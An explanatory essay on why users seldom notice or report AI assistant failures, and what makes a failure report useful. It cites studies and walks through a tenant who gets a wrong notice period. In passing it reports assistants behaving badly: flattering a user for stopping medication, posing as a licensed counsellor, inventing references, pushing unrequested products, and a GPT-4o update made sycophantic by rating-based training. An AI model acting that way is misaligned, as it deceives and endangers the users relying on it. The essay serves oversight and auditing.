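*The Siren Song of LLMs* tested whether people notice manipulation. The researchers showed 34 people 11 short conversations, each with a manipulative reply next to a neutral one, and asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive. Thirty-one people noticed when the assistant added product recommendations that the user hadn't asked for, but only 17 noticed exaggerated flattery. These conditions were unusually favourable, because in ordinary use people usually see only one reply and nobody asks them whether it is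 manipulative.

Seeing a second reply sometimes helped participants notice a problem with the first. In one conversation, the assistant praised a user for stopping their medication. One participant found this heart-warming until they read the neutral reply, which recommended talking to a healthcare provider, and then wondered, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?" Comparing answers with a friend can be a good way to discover that one of them is bad, even though it is a poor way to find out why they differ.

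Beliefs about how an assistant works can also stop people from recognizing manipulation. One participant dismissed a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact" that left "no room for deception or manipulation". Someone who thinks of the assistant as a neutral library would probably react the same way. Other participants noticed something odd but assumed it was normal for language models. These are individual remarks, though, and people who rated their knowledge of AI higher weren't consistently better at spotting manipulation.

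People can miss even absurd mistakes. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, showed 28 people seven made-up conversations. In one, an assistant planning a trip to Hawaii described a hotel inside a volcano and a rare species of flying dog. Four participants missed that the attractions were invented and thought this was good behaviour. The tenant's error is harder to notice, because 30 days is a plausible notice period.

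### Explaining it and moving on

A tenant who does notice the mistake will probably try to get a better answer before thinking about reporting it. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a conversation with a chatbot goes wrong. Most of the 11 who used chatbots for complex work said they repeated or reworded the request. Others started a new chat, switched to a different assistant or finished the job themselves. These responses don't show the company what went wrong, although it can look for signs of trouble in what users type next.

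The explanation a user settles on probably affects which of these they do:

| What the user blames | What they are likely to do | Support for this link |
|---|---|---|
| Their own wording | Reword the question and move on | Studies record the rewording, but seldom the reason for it |
| Chance | Ask again | Inference |
| Personalization | Assume that the problem is theirs alone | Inference |
| The company | Complain in public | Posts by people who did complain |

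The evidence for the first link is weaker than it looks. People may reword a question because that is the quickest thing to try, even if they don't believe the wording was at fault. One person Sharma and colleagues interviewed said, "out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it".

If the tenant blames the wording, they may add the name of their state and get the right answer. The question was partly the problem, since it left out a fact the assistant needed, so the right answer would seem to confirm the tenant's belief. But the assistant is also at fault if it confidently gives a figure instead of asking where the tenant lives, and the next tenant will run into the same fault.

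Blaming chance can hide a failure even when chance is involved. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong figure 5% of the time. If 10,000 tenants ask, about 500 get the wrong figure, and if those 500 ask again, about 475 get the right one. Each of those 475 could reasonably call the first answer a fluke. Only someone who can see many of these conversations would know that the assistant has misinformed about 500 people.

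A tenant who suspects personalization may think the mistake came from something in their own saved memories and would not interest anyone else. They may also be reluctant to share a conversation that seems to draw on private information. But the same belief could lead them to compare answers with other people, because it implies that others would get a different answer.

Users who suspect the company of causing the differences have the clearest reason to speak up, since they think it could undo what it did. The Claude Code complaints show that going public can get a company's attention, especially when users post logs. The complaints don't show how many other people suspected the same thing and said nothing.

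### Whom people blame

People also need someone to report a failure to, and they disagree about who is responsible. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, 34 participants read a conversation in which the assistant posed as a licensed mental health counsellor. Twenty-two blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When the assistant gave a list of academic references that looked partly made up, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. For exaggerated flattery, six blamed the user, and one explained that users "just blindly trust" the model.

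The researchers found that people who saw a reply as deceptive often blamed deliberate design choices, while people who found it normal were more likely to blame the model or the user. Someone who blames the model may see little point in complaining, because a model's bias or "nature" doesn't sound like something anyone can fix. One participant thought the company's disclaimer put it in a "grey area". Another said of a politically slanted answer, "the only thing I can do is not use it".

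People can also blame the user. Participants in Banks's study often criticized the users in the made-up conversations for continuing to argue instead of walking away, and others blamed the programmers. The savvier participants frequently blamed poor prompting, with one saying, "I think the person did not give clear parameters."

People who blame failures on bad prompting have no reason to report them. This could weaken oversight more than their number suggests, because they are probably the people best able to describe a failure precisely. Some participants said they would have gone to another model, which would solve the problem only for them. But Banks gives no count of how many people blamed the prompting, and all of them were judging a stranger's conversation. They might be more or less forgiving when the prompt is their own.

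An assistant's apology may also make a report seem unnecessary. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people chose between apologies from a chatbot that had made a mistake. They generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake, although this varied with the kind of error. In one example, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to a girl who liked problem solving. In its explanatory apology, it attributed the mistake to stereotypes in its training data, and then it suggested engineering.

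The user in this example gets an explanation and a better answer within seconds, so the matter can feel settled even though nobody who could change the chatbot has heard about the problem. The study didn't test whether apologies reduce reporting. The explanation may also be wrong, since models are poor at identifying what influenced their answers.

### How few people use the feedback buttons

The easiest way to report a bad answer to the company is usually the thumbs-down button beneath it, but people rarely press it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat tool for programmers over nine weeks. They pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. About 2% of conversations contained a rating.

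Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, under 4% of which contained any feedback. The analysis counted remarks typed into the chat, such as "wrong", so this figure isn't directly comparable with one based on button presses. A typed remark may improve the next reply, but it doesn't necessarily reach a person who could fix the underlying problem.

If the 500 misinformed tenants rated answers as rarely as the programmers did, the company would get about three ratings. Some of those could be positive, from tenants who hadn't noticed the mistake. The number of complaints might be higher, because people are more likely to rate answers that strike them as very good or very bad. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives this as a reason rated conversations with Claude may not represent ordinary use.

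The people who give feedback may be unusual too. *Constraining Participation* (2024), based on a survey of ChatGPT users, suggests that the feedback features appeal more to frequent users who know about AI. It also found that the interface encouraged quick, individual ratings and discouraged collective feedback, and that users couldn't change their feedback later. A tenant who gave the answer a thumbs-up and learned the truth a month later could not have corrected the rating.

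### Why people pass over the buttons for serious problems

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) looked at 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no feedback tool. They then had 24 experts at eBay evaluate a selection of existing tools, and tested a prototype of their own on 13 eBay users. Each user imagined a particular problem and showed how they would report it.

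The users readily chose the thumbs buttons for an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. For problems they saw as more serious or technical, some skipped the thumbs and looked for a reporting option in a menu or a link to customer support, especially if they thought the thumbs were for voting. Others expected, or at least wanted, to report the problem to the chatbot itself. If this is common, companies may hear least about the most serious failures. The study is too small to show how common it is, and people may report bad medical or legal advice differently from shopping mistakes.

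Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which users preferred to stars and text links, and adding a separate "Report a problem" option. A label such as "Give feedback" helped many people understand that the buttons led to a form.

Some participants doubted that anyone would read their feedback. Most of the products in the study didn't say what would happen to it, or whether it would change the model for everybody or only that user's own results. Without that information, users may rely on their beliefs about personalization, though no study here has tested this. For example, someone who thinks an assistant learns their taste may press thumbs-down to train it, as they would skip a video on TikTok, and assume that the problem is now fixed for them.

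The forms can also make it hard to report that an answer changed. Frik and colleagues found that the forms always covered issues such as relevance, accuracy and tone, but only sometimes covered bias or harm. A complaint that two friends got different answers doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. One product offered "Being lazy" as a category without explaining it. A user who picked it would be reporting an impression of the answer, with no clue to its cause.

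Feedback can make assistants behave worse. In 2025 OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT too flattering, and that a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. People may reward flattery because they like it or because they haven't noticed it. Half of the participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* hadn't noticed it. Ratings can therefore encourage a failure that written reports might have exposed.

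### Why feedback lacks detail

Sharma and colleagues identified four barriers to giving good feedback. They used the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, which say that people should be relevant, truthful and clear, and give the right amount of information. For each barrier, the assistant breaks one of these principles and the user responds by breaking it too:

| Barrier | What the assistant does | What the user does |
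|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Drifts away from the user's goal | Gives up or starts a new chat |
| Verifiability | Gives information without reliable evidence | Skips checking it |
| Communication | Answers unclearly, or doesn't ask what an unclear request means | Struggles to say what is wrong |
| Informativeness | Leaves out important points or adds unwanted ones | Gives too little detail, as in "try again" |

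The 11 experienced users described most of the barriers in their interviews. Most of the five less experienced people simply didn't know they could give feedback.

These barriers concern what people type to the assistant, but they would also make it harder to report a failure to a company. A tenant who doesn't check an answer won't find a failure to report. If they start a new chat and don't keep the old one, nobody else can examine the earlier messages that may have caused the mistake. People also struggled to put problems into words. One participant said that explaining why a response was wrong "is hard", and this is harder still when two answers differ and neither is obviously wrong.

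Better tools may help users give feedback. Sharma and colleagues built a chat interface in which users could comment on particular passages, compare replies side by side and get help turning a vague complaint into specific instructions. In a test, 20 people gave more and better feedback with it than with ordinary ChatGPT. But the researchers chose writing tasks that people could complete well only by giving feedback, so the test can't show whether they would make the same effort in everyday use.

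### Audits by groups of users

A group of users can find things out that a single user can't. *WeAudit* (2025) describes how users expose biased or harmful behaviour by drawing on their own experience, building on each other's findings, and forming and testing hypotheses. Researchers call this user auditing. Folk theories can help because a group can test a shared theory as a hypothesis. A group can check "It suggests lower salaries to women" as it stands, but to check "it's been nerfed", somebody first has to say what should have got worse.

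Companies have invited some of this work, and *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples. In 2021 Twitter offered a bounty to members of the public who found bias in its image-cropping software. More than 2,000 people later tried to make chatbots misbehave at an event at the DEF CON hacking conference. The case for involving ordinary users is that they come across failures in everyday situations that experts didn't think to test.

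WeAudit is a system for users to audit text-to-image models. Users explore prompts and inspect the results, then reflect on, report, discuss and verify what they find. In a several-week field study, users found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and professionals who work on AI products found their reports useful. The method might work less well for chat assistants, because comparing long written answers takes more effort than comparing two sets of pictures.

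Discussion alone can make a false theory look convincing, because people who got the same odd answer by chance are more likely to reply to a post about it than people who didn't. Readers may then look for something the people who replied have in common.

A group can avoid this by agreeing on the exact prompt and the number of repeats beforehand, then collecting every answer, including the dull ones. If only some members get the odd answer, but they get it repeatedly and only with memory on, personalization is a much better explanation than chance.

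Audit results also have to be usable. Besides a summary of failures, the four professionals Park and colleagues interviewed needed to know what the audit had covered, how people had produced each finding and whether they could reproduce it after a fix. A list of 50 bad answers means little if the reader doesn't know whether people tried 60 prompts or 60,000.

### Finding somewhere to report a flaw

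In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. They found that many AI researchers didn't know about existing ways to report flaws, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, which might put off someone whose evidence is a private conversation.

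The systems also collect very different information. One has 53 fields, while an OpenAI form for security problems has seven. A longer form makes a flaw easier to investigate but discourages people from filling it in.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people can use it on a website, through an API or inside another company's product. Most of the reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box, so a user who reports only that "Claude said this" could be referring to many different systems.

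FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Such material needs separate handling because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Six fields are compulsory, though a detailed report can have up to 30. The tool then produces a file that the user can keep or send to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once.

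FLARE-AI accepts reports of a wide range of problems. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow violations of a stated or implied policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. Legal advice that differs because of a user's race would probably qualify, but a film list that differs from a friend's hardly would. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether their tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. They designed it with experts, and a tenant who received one wrong answer is unlikely to have heard of it.

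### What a useful report contains

A report is most useful when it lets someone else produce the failure again and rule out other explanations for it:

| What to include | Explanation it helps to test |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt and everything before it in the chat | "You asked it differently" |
| The date, time and time zone | "They changed it" |
| The product, model, version and settings | The answers came from different systems |
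| Whether memory and custom instructions were on, and what happened with them off | "It knows me" |
| The number of repeats and how many failed | "It's random" |

The prompt in a failure report has to be exact because a paraphrase may leave out words that affected the answer. "I asked about notice for a rent increase" doesn't show whether the tenant wrote "It's 30 days, right?" With the original text, an investigator can send the same words and then change them one at a time. The earlier messages matter too, because the topic of a conversation can influence the answer to a later question.

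The date and time of a failure let the company look up which model, system prompt and experiments were in use then. This is especially helpful because users often can't see the version. If the same prompt worked on Monday and failed repeatedly on Friday, the company knows which days to compare, though the timing alone doesn't show that the company changed anything.

Users should copy the name of the model from the screen instead of asking the assistant, which may get it wrong. They should also say whether they used the website, an app or an API, since these can give different answers even when the model has the same name. For a legal question, the report should also include the user's location, because the correct answer can depend on it.

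If the failure still happens with memory and custom instructions off, stored information about the user isn't needed to produce it. People who report the result with memory off also don't have to send a list of memories, which may include details about their health or finances.

Repeats are probably the item people leave out most often, because one bad answer feels like enough proof. But if the assistant gets the question wrong 20% of the time, an investigator who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing the right answer and might conclude there is no problem. With ten tries, the chance of missing the failure falls to about 11% (0.8¹⁰).

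Knowing the failure rate also helps in checking whether a fix worked. If the assistant used to fail 20% of the time, 14 correct answers in a row would be fairly good evidence that the rate has fallen, because that would happen only about 4% of the time if nothing had changed. For a failure that happened 5% of the time, it would take 59 correct answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

People may leave details out of reports because they think the company already has them. Many users who tested Frik and colleagues' prototype said they probably wouldn't bother to add a screenshot, and some assumed that the session record would supply all the context. That record can include the prompt and the time, but it can't include an answer a friend got from another company's assistant, or the results of repeating the prompt if the user never did so.

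The tenant could write "Your AI gets the law wrong", which is true but gives an investigator almost nothing to work with. A better report would include the exact question, the relevant law and the name of the model. It would also say that the tenant asked the question on the website on the afternoon of November 3, in ten new chats with memory and custom instructions off, and got 30 days six times and 60 days four times. Anyone who sends the same question several times should then see the mistake quickly, unless the company has changed something since.
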